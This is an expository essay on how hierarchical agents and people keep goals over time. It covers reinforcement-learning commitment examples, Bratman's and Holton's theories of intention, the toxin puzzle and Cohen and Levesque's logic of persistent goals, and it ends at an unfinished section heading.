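# How Hierarchical Agents Keep a Goal Over Time, and Whether the Goal Is Their Own

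## The problem of keeping a chosen goal

An agent, in the broad sense used in philosophy, psychology and computer science, is anything that acts in order to bring something about, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Many agents could pursue any of several goals and have to choose one. They could choose again every second, but mostly they do not. People stay with a chosen goal for hours or years, and engineers build many artificial agents to do something similar, usually by splitting them into a slow upper level that selects a goal and a fast lower level that works towards it. An agent built this way is called a hierarchical controller.

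### An agent acting in steps

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from the results of their actions, has a small vocabulary for this. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each time step, the robot is in some *state*, here only the charge of its battery, high or low. It takes an *action*, which can be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to the charger. It then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number. The reward is one for each can and minus three if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low."

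Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs some way to weigh a reward now against a reward later. The usual way is to add them up with shrinking weights,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows that policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a worked figure: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84. An agent that discounts therefore has a reason to hurry. Murphy also offers a reading of $\gamma$ that makes the hurry look less arbitrary, namely that at each step there is a chance of $1 - \gamma$ that the whole interaction ends before the next one.

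In the textbook set-up, the agent does not choose its reward. Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. They put the reward there even when the agent's own body or circuitry computes it, because the reward defines the task. Gershman (2025) drops that assumption in *Subjective functions*. Gershman's agent picks a goal state $g$, and the reward is then 1 in $g$ and 0 everywhere else, so changing $g$ changes the reward even though the world stays the same. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. The skiers notice different things, consider different moves and find different outcomes rewarding.

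A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent is currently choosing its actions to bring about, so an agent can have one goal at one step and a different goal at the next. *Reselection* is choosing again among all the available goals, whether or not the agent picks the same one again.

### Ten steps left or right

An agent starts at position 0 on a line, with one goal at −10 and another at +10. Each step moves it one place. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. How well the agent does depends on how it handles its choice of goal.

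Take first a *reselector*, which tosses a fair coin before every step, adopts whichever goal the coin picks out, and moves one place towards it. At every moment it has a goal and acts sensibly on it. But its path is a symmetric random walk, and it is very slow. Write $h(x)$ for the average number of steps it still needs from position $x$. One step takes it left or right with equal chance, so

$$h(x) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h(x-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(x+1), \qquad h(-10) = h(10) = 0,$$

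and the solution is $h(x) = 100 - x^2$. From the midpoint the reselector needs 100 steps on average. Even at +9, with a goal one step away, it needs 19. With discounting, its starting position is worth about 0.46, where walking straight to either end would make it worth 0.90.

A *maximiser* also chooses afresh before every step, but it chooses the goal with the higher value. At 0 the two goals tie, each worth $0.99^{10} = 0.904$, so it has to pick one arbitrarily. Buridan's ass faces the same problem in the old philosophical puzzle, where it starves between two equal piles of hay because it cannot decide. If the maximiser goes right, then at +1 the right-hand goal is nine steps away and worth 0.914, while the left-hand goal is eleven steps away and worth 0.895. Every further step to the right widens the gap, so the maximiser keeps going right and arrives in ten steps, even though it chooses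 again before each one.

A *committed agent* tosses a coin once, at 0, stores the result and walks. It also takes ten steps.

Speed alone does not explain why an agent should commit. The reselector is slow because its choices ignore its current position, and the maximiser avoids this problem without remembering any earlier choice. An observer could not tell the maximiser from the committed agent by watching them walk from 0 to +10.

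Now suppose a gust of wind blows both agents back from +3 to −2. The maximiser compares eight steps to the left (worth 0.923) with twelve to the right (0.886) and turns round. The committed agent still has "right" stored and may walk all twelve. The two rules conflict outright only when the gust pushes the agents past the midpoint. If it dropped them at +1, both would keep going right. At exactly 0, the maximiser would face its old tie again and might go either way.

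Whether the committed agent walks the twelve steps depends on how strong its commitment is. It might have a rule for *reconsideration*, or reopening the question of whether to keep its goal, and being blown five places off course might trigger it. Without such a rule, the agent would head for +10 even from −9, one step from the other goal. Humans fall somewhere in between. In *Intention beyond desire* (2023), Cheng, Zhao and colleagues found that most people kept to their original destination in a computer game with this design.

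### Persistence and commitment

*Persistence* means that an agent pursues the same goal over many steps, whatever the cause. *Commitment* is persistence that comes from a stored choice that resists reselection, so the agent may keep a goal it would not now choose afresh. The maximiser and the committed agent both persist, but the maximiser keeps its goal only because that goal still ranks best each time it chooses. A record of what the agent did can show persistence, but commitment concerns what the agent would do if its goal stopped being the best one, so checking for it requires either making another goal better or examining the agent's mechanism.

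The mechanism for keeping a goal can be very simple. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, describes an agent that decides at every step, along with its action, whether its current goal is done. The agent copies the goal forward unchanged until it decides the goal is done, and then the upper level samples a new one. Murphy remarks that this is stronger than giving the lower level a newly sampled goal at every step, and the reselector shows how much stronger.

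The committed agent can also be described as a maximiser with odd values. If the stored goal counts as part of the state and changing it carries a penalty, walking right from −2 maximises value once the penalty exceeds about 0.036, the gap between 0.923 and 0.886. Gershman points out that any two-level problem of this kind can be rewritten as a single-level one with a larger state. But the larger state includes the stored goal, so what the agent does at −2 still depends on what it chose at 0 as well as on its position, and this dependence is what "commitment" means.

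The maximiser's persistence is also fragile. At +1 it depends on a difference of 0.018 between two values. An agent on a known line can compute those values exactly, but an agent that has to learn them works with estimates, and an error larger than 0.018 can reverse its choice. According to *SUN* (2026), a paper on how learning agents explore, an agent that compares goals at every step while its estimates are still shifting may pick a different goal each time and act almost at random. The maximiser then behaves, in effect, like the reselector. The values themselves can also change. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) describes simulated agents whose needs drain like leaking tanks, so the strongest motive at one moment need not be the strongest at the next. The paper calls the resulting cycling between motives "motive fluttering". Commitment may therefore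 help agents with rough estimates or changing needs, even though a perfectly informed maximiser gains nothing from it on a line where the values stay fixed. But *SUN* also notes that an agent may commit to a goal it cannot reach, and then possibly not explore at all.

### What holds a goal, when to drop it, and whose it is

The example leaves three questions open. The first is what holds the goal in place. On the line, it was either the continuing pull of the better option or a stored choice. It could also be something outside the agent, such as a *principal* (the person or agent it acts for) who keeps repeating the instruction.

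Designers disagree a good deal about when an agent should give up a goal. The agent in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) selects a goal only when it has finished the current one or when a new one has just come up. The first condition keeps it from alternating among competing goals. A gust of wind meets neither condition, so an agent following this rule would walk the twelve steps. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) reduces the question to a single number, the steps a subgoal stays in force before the upper level revises it. A small number lets the agent adapt quickly, while a large one keeps it committed at the risk that the subgoal becomes outdated. Gershman also sees both sides. An agent that separates choosing from pursuing may persevere with a poor goal, as people are known to do, but perseverance may help when many goals compete for attention, computation is scarce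 or rewards are rare.

Is the goal the agent's own? The answers to the other two questions may not settle this one. Two cases suggest that an agent can keep a goal and defend it against distraction even when the goal is not its own.

Persistence is neither sufficient nor necessary for a goal to be a person's own. A woman has sought heroin every day for nine years. She detests the craving, has tried four times to get rid of it, and would gladly take a pill that removed it. Few goals are so persistent, yet in a plain sense this one is not hers. (The philosopher John Searle, whom Cheng and colleagues discuss, makes the related point that addicts are among the few people whose desires drive their actions directly.) A man decides at noon, without reservations, to swim across a lake. At 12:40 he hears thunder and gives up the idea. The goal was his the whole time, though it lasted only forty minutes.

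The craving is also the woman's in the thin sense that it is nobody else's, and an account of ownership has to allow for this. But this sense doesn't support a link between owning a desire and how long it lasts, because the craving was already hers in this sense on the first day.

Commitment to a goal is no better evidence than mere persistence that the goal is the agent's own. In *What Keeps Us Committed*, Kaufmann distinguishes "gritted-teeth" commitment, sustained by discipline, from "engaged" commitment, sustained by passion. Two people could keep the same goal for equally long and resist the same temptations, yet relate to it quite differently.

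Artificial agents also complicate the question of whether a goal is the agent's own, because somebody designed them. Sutton and Barto describe the reward signal as the designer's way of telling the agent what the designer wants achieved, which suggests that the goal is the designer's. A goal that an agent selects for itself, as in Gershman's scheme, seems more like its own. But the designer also supplied the selection rule, so it is unclear how far selecting a goal makes it the agent's own.

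### Two senses of "hierarchical"

The word "hierarchical" has different meanings on the two sides of this subject. In engineering it refers to levels of control. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the common pattern of its day as a collection of behaviours, each of which turns states into low-level actions, plus a gating function that selects which behaviour acts based on the state of the environment. A gate that responds only to the present state can switch at every step, much as the maximiser can, so a hierarchy of control doesn't commit to anything unless it also has a stored goal or something that serves the same function.

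In the philosophy of action, "hierarchy" usually refers to levels of desire. A smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. The upper desire is about the lower one. It need not be slower, it doesn't control the lower desire, and people often act against it. The woman with the craving has such levels of desire, and they conflict. In a heating system, a timer may set the target temperature while a thermostat runs the boiler. That system has two levels of control, one slow and one fast, but no desires about desires.

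Some philosophers explain what makes a goal one's own by levels of desire. A slow level that sets goals for a fast level is a level of control, and it is no evidence that a machine has levels of desire. Readers who know the philosophy could easily confuse the two when a paper describes "hierarchical agents", so from here on "hierarchical" on its own refers to levels of control.

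## Bratman's theory of intention and the case for sticking to a plan

The committed agent in the opening example stores a choice at 0 and acts on it later. The human counterpart of that stored choice is an *intention*, a state that settles what to do and then guides later reasoning and action. Many philosophers used to doubt that intention was a separate state. When a woman raises her arm to hail a cab, she wants a cab and believes that raising her arm will get her one. On the older view, her intention is just that desire and belief, suitably connected to the movement. The American philosopher Michael Bratman rejected this view in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He began with intentions for the future, which exist before any movement, and described them by what they do in a person's planning.

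### A flight on Sunday

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) restates the theory with the example of a traveller in a hotel who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

The plan is *partial*. It specifies the flight but not when to leave the hotel or how to reach the airport. That is fine early in the weekend, because the traveller can fill in the rest as the flight approaches. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that plans can also leave out the order of steps. Someone who plans to cook pasta has to buy the food before cooking, but needn't decide whether to pick up the pasta or the oil first.

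Once the traveller has settled on the flight, they must decide in time how to get to the airport, a demand Bratman calls *means-end coherence*. An afternoon limousine is available, but the traveller also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the limousine however comfortable it is. A cab and a bus remain, both after the meeting, and the traveller chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. The intention to fly and the plan to meet the friend together determine which options the traveller compares, but the intention to fly is not itself a factor in the comparison.

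If the traveller then decides to take a cab at six on Sunday, and notices when that time comes, the traveller will normally look for a cab. In the meantime, the traveller mostly doesn't reconsider whether to fly home. Bratman treats this resistance to reconsideration as part of what makes the state an intention, though it has limits. If the airline cancels the flight, the traveller must think again, since nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they cannot do.

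This last point separates intentions from desires. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman notes that a person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but that intending both would be a mistake. In another example from the paper, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines will shut down if both shots are about to land, but sensibly tries for both to raise the chance of hitting one. Bratman denies that the player intends to hit each target, because those two intentions would clash with what the player knows. Yet the player is aiming at both, so a person can pursue two goals that cannot both be achieved, and intentions are a narrower class than goals.

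### Why decide in advance

Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do only when the time comes to act. Deliberation takes time and effort, which are often scarce at that moment, and people need to coordinate with others and with their future selves.

Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and on the way she learns that a string quartet is also playing. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report", a judgement based on what one knows so far, and on that view the news about the quartet reopens her decision. Bratman thinks whether she should reopen it depends on what would happen if she did. She might still choose the theatre, or she might switch to the quartet and gain either enough to justify the effort of reconsidering or too little. If she would switch and gain too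 little, it is reasonable for her to go to the theatre, even though she would have chosen the quartet had she stopped to think.

A gust has blown the agent on the line back to −2, where its stored goal is twelve steps away and the other goal eight. If it has to stand still for $k$ steps to work out where it is and which goal is nearer, switching takes $8 + k$ steps in all, so thinking saves steps only if $k$ is less than 4. At −9, the stored goal is nineteen steps away and the other goal one, so thinking for up to seventeen steps would still save steps.

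But the agent doesn't know that it is at −2 until it has stopped to think. People are in the same position, and Bratman holds that they seldom deliberate about whether to deliberate, relying instead on habits that prompt them to reconsider in some circumstances and not in others. We should therefore judge the habit by its long-run results. Suppose thinking takes three steps and gusts leave the agent sometimes at −2 and sometimes at +1. At −2, pausing to think raises the value of its position from 0.886 to 0.895. At +1 it was already right to continue, so pausing lowers the value from 0.914 to 0.886. The loss is about three times the gain, so the agent does better with a habit of walking on unless it lands at −2 at least three times as often as at +1. With that habit, an agent at −2 walks twelve steps when three steps of thinking and eight of walking would have been enough.

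This has the structure of rule utilitarianism, the view that we should judge rules by their consequences and particular acts by the rules, and it faces the same objection. J. J. C. Smart asked why anyone who cares about consequences should keep a rule when breaking it plainly does more good, and called keeping it superstitious rule-worship. Bratman responds by restricting the theory so that habits govern only cases that are not obvious. If it is obvious to a person that reconsidering would lead to a change worth the trouble, and there is no special reason to distrust that judgement, the person has to reconsider.

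Coordination adds to the case for firm habits. The traveller's spouse has arranged to be at the airport on Sunday, so dropping the flight would also disrupt the spouse's plans. If you know that a friend rarely reconsiders plans, you will be more willing to arrange lunch with that friend and to go out of your way to be there. A writer who expects to keep working on a book has reason to make sacrifices for it in the first months. These benefits come from being predictable, and they would remain even if thinking took no time or effort. They also don't depend on the plan's goal. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman describes the ability to settle on plans as a kind of universal means, useful for pursuing very different goals.

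### Whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires

Some philosophers deny that intentions are a separate kind of state. David Velleman has argued that an intention is a kind of belief. Michael Ridge reduces intentions to desires combined with beliefs about means, as does Sinhababu (2013) in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. If Ridge and Sinhababu are right, a person's persistence depends on which desires are strongest, with no additional role for a stored choice.

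In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton argues against the reduction with the case of a smoker who would rather give up soon than never. Just before each cigarette, however, the smoker prefers smoking it to resisting it, and one more cigarette is always compatible with giving up soon. An agent who always acted on the strongest desire of the moment would therefore never stop, yet some people with these preferences do.

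A defender of the reduction can repair it in two ways. One is to add a strong desire to be resolute, which the smoker can't satisfy if they smoke after the chosen date. The other is to add the beliefs "if I resist this cigarette I'll give up for good" and "if I don't, I never will." Holton finds both repairs partly plausible but thinks they misdescribe the experience. Both treat sticking to a resolution as just a stronger desire winning, whereas people usually feel that they are struggling against a desire. They also show signs of physical effort, such as raised pulse and blood pressure.

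Holton's main evidence for a separate faculty of willpower is *ego depletion*, the apparent finding that self-control runs down with use. In one experiment, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of the available chocolates gave up sooner on a puzzle. Holton warned that this work was too recent to be secure, and large replications across many laboratories have since found little or no effect. The smoker's case doesn't depend on those experiments, but without them Holton's argument relies heavily on what effort feels like, and a conflict between two desires can also feel like effort.

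The dispute matters less for persistence than it might seem. A desire to be resolute has no effect without a record of what one resolved to do, so the first repair still needs a stored choice. Cariani similarly argues that whatever intentions consist of, they function differently from mere desires, and that this is reason enough to treat the two separately when designing artificial agents.

### Reasons from nothing

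If intending to do something gave a person a reason to do it, anyone could create reasons at will. A man with no good reason to walk to Alaska could give himself one by deciding to go. Bratman calls this *bootstrapping* and agrees that it is unacceptable.

Bratman replies that an intention is not a further reason for the intended act. It provides *framework reasons*, which bear on what to deliberate about and which options to admit, as when the traveller's plans ruled out the limousine. Their force comes from the benefits of planning in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) raises a dilemma for this view. If those general benefits give the planner a reason to carry out the particular plan, the bootstrapping problem returns. If they don't, Bratman is recommending that people act irrationally because the habit is useful.

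Bratman later took up an idea of John Broome's that avoids both. On this view, the norm of means-end coherence forbids a combination of attitudes: intending to fly, believing that flying requires a ride to the airport, and not intending to get a ride. Someone in that state can satisfy the norm equally well by arranging a ride or by giving up the flight, so the norm does nothing to keep a goal in place. If anything in Bratman's theory does that, it is the separate demand for stability.

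Holton has a different answer, which works for *resolutions*, the intentions people form partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. Suppose a young smoker would do well to stop soon, though no single morning's cigarette does noticeable harm. Smoking this morning is reasonable if she has resolved to stop next week, but not if she has resolved to stop today. The resolution alone seems to determine what is reasonable, which looks like bootstrapping. Holton replies that it gives her a reason not to *reconsider* when the craving comes, not a reason not to smoke. If she does reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may reasonably end up smoking.

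Others accept that resolutions create reasons. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* appeals to the way people talk. Someone doing yoga at six in the morning can explain it by saying she told herself last night that she would. This is weak evidence, because her answer may explain why she is doing yoga without showing that she ought to. Bales and Handfield (2021) also hold that resolutions provide reasons, but they argue from the way temptation shifts people's judgements along with their desires. On their view, a resolution still provides some reason to act after the person has begun to reconsider it, which is more than Holton allows.

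### Sunk costs and the authority of coherence

Sticking to a plan can look like the sunk cost fallacy. The Stanford News article *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* illustrates Bratman's norm of stability with Anna, who has a toothache and has already ordered a taxi to the dentist. Because she has ordered it, she shouldn't skip the appointment. An economist would object that the fare is irrelevant if she loses it whether or not she goes.

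The economist is right about the fare, but Bratman's argument doesn't depend on it. If Anna cancels, she will have to find another appointment and rearrange whatever she had fitted around this one. That effort is still ahead of her, so it is an ordinary reason not to cancel. An intention is also supposed to resist reconsideration from the moment she forms it, before she has spent anything. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has defended something closer to honouring sunk costs, the wish that one's earlier efforts not be in vain. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman grants that this wish can sometimes be sensible, but notes that it cannot explain why intentions in general should resist reconsideration. For example, someone who decided this morning to drink little this evening has made no sacrifice that could turn out to be in vain.

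A more radical objection is that norms of plan coherence have no authority at all. Niko Kolodny, Joseph Raz and Sergio Tenenbaum have each argued in this direction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view that these requirements are a "myth". If Anna books the dentist and another appointment for the same hour, she will miss one of them. On this view, her reasons for keeping each appointment already explain why the double booking is a mistake, and a further rule against inconsistent plans adds nothing.

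Bratman took seriously the question of why people's plans must be consistent when their wishes need not be. His original answer was that coherent and stable planning gets people more of what they want in the long run. That explains why the general capacity is worth having, but not what is wrong with an incoherent plan when the incoherence does no harm. On that point, Kolodny's side seems to have the better argument. Bratman later sought a second justification for the norms of planning, based on self-governance. As part of that attempt, *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) examines whether the norms would survive a planner's own reflection.

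### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) isolates the question of whether having formed an intention can by itself justify acting on it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention. If you have it, you receive the money in the morning and keep it whether or not you drink the toxin.

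Let $M$ be what the money is worth to you and $s$ the harm of a day's illness, with $M$ much larger than $s$. Tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not. If it is there, drinking leaves you with $M - s$ and not drinking leaves you with $M$. If it isn't, drinking leaves you with $-s$ and not drinking with 0. Drinking leaves you worse off by $s$ in both cases, so if you are rational you won't drink. You can work this out at midnight, and it is hard to see how you could intend to do something you are sure you won't do. So you don't get the money. But a person who could form the intention and then drink would end up with $M - s$, far more than your 0.

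Edward McClennen concludes that you should be a *resolute chooser*, someone who adopts a plan because following it through has better results than any alternative, and then follows it through even when every remaining consideration favours stopping. He also argues that Bratman should agree. If planning is valuable because it coordinates a person's earlier and later selves, the toxin offer is a coordination problem between the midnight self and the afternoon self, and a policy of not reconsidering solves it.

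Bratman agrees that coordination has benefits beyond saving thought, but he rejects McClennen's conclusion because of the same restriction that answered Smart. By the afternoon, it is obvious that drinking the toxin does you no good, and a habit that made you drink it anyway would be a form of rule-worship. Others defend McClennen's side by arguing that if the intention is rational, so is the drinking. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) argues that this strategy fails.

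Holton agrees with Bratman that if you reconsider in the afternoon, you should revise your intention. Whether you should reconsider at all is a separate and harder question, because two sensible habits conflict. It is generally wise to rethink an intention once it no longer has a purpose, and here the money is already in your account. It is also generally wise not to rethink a resolution when you feel the reluctance it was meant to withstand. Toxin offers are too rare for anyone to have developed a habit for them. But Holton suggests that if most necessities came on such terms, we would bring up our children not to reconsider, and we would think this perfectly rational.

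Something similar happens in ordinary life. You help me move house today because I have agreed to help you next week. Once my furniture is in place, I have nothing more to gain by helping you, but if you had expected me to reason that way, you wouldn't have come. We are both better off if I am someone who doesn't reconsider. This seems to be Holton's strongest case, but it differs importantly from the toxin case because you have relied on me and would suffer if I stayed at home, whereas nobody loses anything if I don't drink the toxin.

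### One glass at the party

Temptation is much more common than situations like the toxin puzzle. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman considers someone with a policy of drinking one glass of wine. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, his example is a person who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party that night. She knows that at the party she will come to think drinking more is better, and that afterwards she will think it was a mistake.

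The discounting in the opening example can't produce such a reversal, because with a constant discount factor the passing of time changes the value of two future rewards by the same proportion, so their order never changes. But George Ainslie, a psychiatrist whose work Holton draws on, argued that people's discounting is *hyperbolic*, meaning that a reward's present value falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A simple version divides the reward by one plus the delay. Suppose heavy drinking at nine in the evening is worth 4 and a clear head at eight the next morning is worth 10, with delays in hours. At nine in the morning, the drinking is worth $4/13$, about 0.31, and the clear head $10/24$, about 0.42. At nine in the evening, the drinking is worth 4 and the clear head $10/12$, about 0.83, so the passing of time alone has reversed their order.

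If she sticks to one glass at the party, she acts against her judgement at the time of what is best, which philosophers usually consider irrational. If she drinks more, she abandons a good resolution for exactly the reason it was meant to guard against. She could avoid the problem by betting with a friend beforehand, which would give her a new reason to stop at one, but people often resist temptation without a bet.

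Bratman's earlier solution, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, is a test of later regret. Holton's lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give it two conditions: you would be glad at the end of the plan if you stuck to the resolution, and you would regret it if you didn't. The drinker meets both, since tomorrow she will be pleased if she had one glass and sorry if she had five. In the toxin case you meet neither, because if you drank the toxin you would think the illness pointless, and if you didn't you would be rich and well.

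The test gives the right answers here, but regret is unreliable evidence because people get used to what they have done. A man who keeps a foolish resolution to cut off his brother may grow proud of it, and would have been ashamed if he had weakened. He passes both clauses of the test, though the resolution was foolish. In the lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), Holton gives regret a smaller role, as a sign that someone has made a mistake, not as what makes it a mistake.

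Holton's own solution is again that the drinker can rationally refuse to reconsider. She isn't overruling her present judgement, because she doesn't have to form one while the question stays closed. One obstacle is the principle that you shouldn't form an intention if you believe you should revise it if you later reconsidered it. Holton rejects this principle with a naval example. An officer under attack knows only that the attacker is somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The officer could calculate the exact position and fire one missile, but other attacks are coming, so the sensible plan is to fire a barrage across the whole arc and attend to them. If the officer did reconsider, a single missile would be the better choice, but the plan is still rational because the officer has good reason not to reconsider. Holton therefore accepts only a weaker principle, which rules out intentions that you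 believe you should later reconsider *and* revise.

In his review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Carl Ginet observes that Holton doesn't say how the weaker principle allows ordinary resolutions but rules out the toxin case. Ginet's explanation is that the drinker, in the morning, regards the change of mind she expects that night as a change for the worse, so she can reasonably hope that her habits will stop her from thinking it over. The person in the toxin case has no such hope, because at midnight she regards the change of mind she expects the next day as entirely correct. This seems a better way to separate the cases than regret, because it depends on what the person believes when she resolves.

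Holton describes a resolution as an intention backed by a second intention not to abandon the first. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* raises the practical objection that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. A drinker who can talk herself out of a one-glass limit can use the same means to drop her intention not to reconsider it. Holton would have to answer that willpower and trained habit keep the resolution in place, which brings back the disputed psychology.

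Bratman came to think that not reconsidering a plan couldn't fully explain why people stick to it, since people sometimes reconsider in the middle of the party and still stop at one glass. His later theory, in the collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), explains why they stop by appealing to what self-governance over time requires. Ulysses, tied to the mast, succeeds in controlling his later conduct, but he isn't governing himself while the sirens sing. To govern herself over time, a person must act at each moment from her standpoint at that moment, and her choices must connect from one moment to the next.

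Bratman models the connections between a person's intentions at different times on people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts to what the other is doing. A job candidate who settles this afternoon on a strategy for this evening's interview is related to her later self in a similar way. This afternoon she counts on her later intention to carry out the strategy, and this evening she fills in the details to fit what she began. Her earlier self can influence her later self but not the reverse, and the same is true of successive generations who build a cathedral together.

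If a person cares about governing herself in this way, then at the party she has a reason to stop at one glass that she didn't have when she merely compared drinks, because stopping continues what she started. If this matters enough to her, it changes her view of what is best now, and she can stop without acting against that view. Bratman admits that it won't always matter enough. The theory offers no reason to stop to somebody who cares little about such continuity. It is also less clear why the same concern wouldn't favour drinking the toxin, if somebody had somehow formed the intention to drink it.

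### Keeping a goal once the question is open

The underlying difficulty, as Hinchman (2017) states it, is that an intention is supposed to make it rational to follow through even if you would drop it if you deliberated again, but what is rational for you now surely depends on how things look to you now. Hinchman answers that people who commit themselves expect to be "swept along" by a story they are taking part in. Bratman thinks the connections among plans are more basic than any story. On either view, being justified in not deliberating again does not by itself justify carrying on after you have deliberated and found that a different goal is better.

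The argument from limited time supports only not reconsidering the plan. Once the agent at −2 has spent three steps working out where it is, it can't get them back. It then has eight steps to go if it turns round and twelve if it carries on, so it should turn round. Holton's defence of resolutions has nearly the same limit, since a resolution loses its special protection as soon as the person reopens the question.

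Coordination may seem to give a stronger reason to keep a goal, but a maximiser that cared about other people would take that reason into account too. If a friend is waiting at +10 because of the agent's earlier choice, walking the twelve steps may well be right. The maximiser would also walk them, because the waiting friend now makes +10 the better goal. If +10 would still be the worse goal after counting the friend, coordination supports only the habit of not reconsidering, which is what made the agent worth waiting for.

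Self-governance does give a reason to keep a goal after reconsidering it, most clearly when neither option is better. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, thinks again, and still finds the two loyalties cannot be compared. He could switch without ever going against his judgement at the time. But if he keeps switching, he will never see either course through, and on Bratman's view he then governs himself less well over time. The committed agent that the wind blows back to exactly 0 faces a simpler version of his choice, and a concern for continuity would give it a reason to keep going right. At the party, the same concern has to outweigh the drinker's real preference for the other option, and it does so only by changing what she prefers overall. Even so, without the morning's resolution she would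 have chosen to drink more.

Only McClennen's argument supports carrying on after the person has asked whether to continue and concluded that, all things considered, she should stop. Carrying on makes her ill for an afternoon, which by then does her no good.

Bratman suspects that this drawback matters less to a designer. The planning-agent architectures that researchers built on the theory need some rule for reconsidering plans, and the designer can choose whichever rule works best over the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep a plan that is obviously no longer worth it. Smart's objection doesn't arise, because the designer who justifies the rule isn't the agent who has to follow it. A machine able to examine the reasons for its own rules would be what Bratman calls a reflective agent. It would have to both justify the rule and follow it, so it would face the question of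 why it should keep the rule in a case where breaking it plainly does better.

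## Logical definitions of commitment

Bratman's theory explains what intentions do for people. A programmer who wants to build intentions into a machine also needs to know the exact conditions under which the machine may drop one. *Intention is choice with commitment*, published in 1990 by the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, included those conditions in its definition of intention.

### Persistent goals

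Cohen and Levesque describe an agent by means of *possible worlds*, each of which is a complete course of events. The agent believes $p$, written $\mathrm{BEL}(p)$, if $p$ is true in every world it thinks it might be living in. It chooses some of these worlds, and $\mathrm{GOAL}(p)$ means that $p$ is true in every chosen one. Write $\Diamond p$ for "$p$ is true now or later", $\Box p$ for "$p$ is true from now on", and $\mathrm{LATER}(p)$ for "$p$ is false now but will become true". Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates the definition of a *persistent goal*:

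$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(p) \equiv \mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}\,p) \wedge \mathrm{BEL}(\neg p) \wedge \mathrm{BEFORE}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(p) \vee \mathrm{BEL}(\Box \neg p),\; \neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}\,p)\big)$$

Let $p$ be "the cup is on the desk". A robot has $p$ as a persistent goal if it wants the cup to be on the desk, believes the cup isn't there yet, and keeps wanting this at least until it believes either that the cup is there or that it never will be.

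An agent with a persistent goal does not drop it because it discovers a better one. If the committed agent on the line has +10 as a persistent goal, it will walk there even from −9. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) calls such an agent "fanatically" committed.

### Intentions and their side effects

An intention to do something is then a special kind of persistent goal. An agent intends an action $a$ if it has the persistent goal of having done $a$ immediately after believing that it was about to do $a$. The belief requirement rules out accidents, so a robot that intends to press a lift button and then accidentally bumps the button with its elbow has not yet done what it intended.

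The definition of intending an outcome needs a further condition, because an agent can cause what it wants in a way it did not intend. In an example by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a nephew sets out to kill his uncle, drives badly because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Cohen and Levesque therefore require the agent to have been prepared to accept the particular events that produced the outcome as a way of producing it.

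People don't intend everything they expect to cause. A patient may be sure that having a tooth filled will hurt without intending the pain. But all her chosen worlds are worlds she believes possible, so if she believes that fillings always hurt, every chosen world with a filling also contains pain. The pain is a $\mathrm{GOAL}$ only in the thin sense that it occurs in all her chosen worlds, as tomorrow's sunrise does. It need not be a persistent goal. If the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic, the patient can drop the pain as a goal even though it has neither happened nor become impossible, whereas she must keep the filling as a goal until one of those conditions is met.

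Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this solution depends on the patient changing her mind. If she believes to the end that fillings hurt, and goes through with it, she turns out to have had a persistent goal of being in pain. In their own logic, an agent's goal worlds may include some that she doesn't believe possible, so the patient's can include one with a painless filling even if she is certain that the real one will hurt. This fits dental patients better, since they would welcome a painless filling whether or not they think one is possible. The patient can still plan for the pain she expects, for example by bringing a painkiller.

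### Fetching a cup while the user wants it

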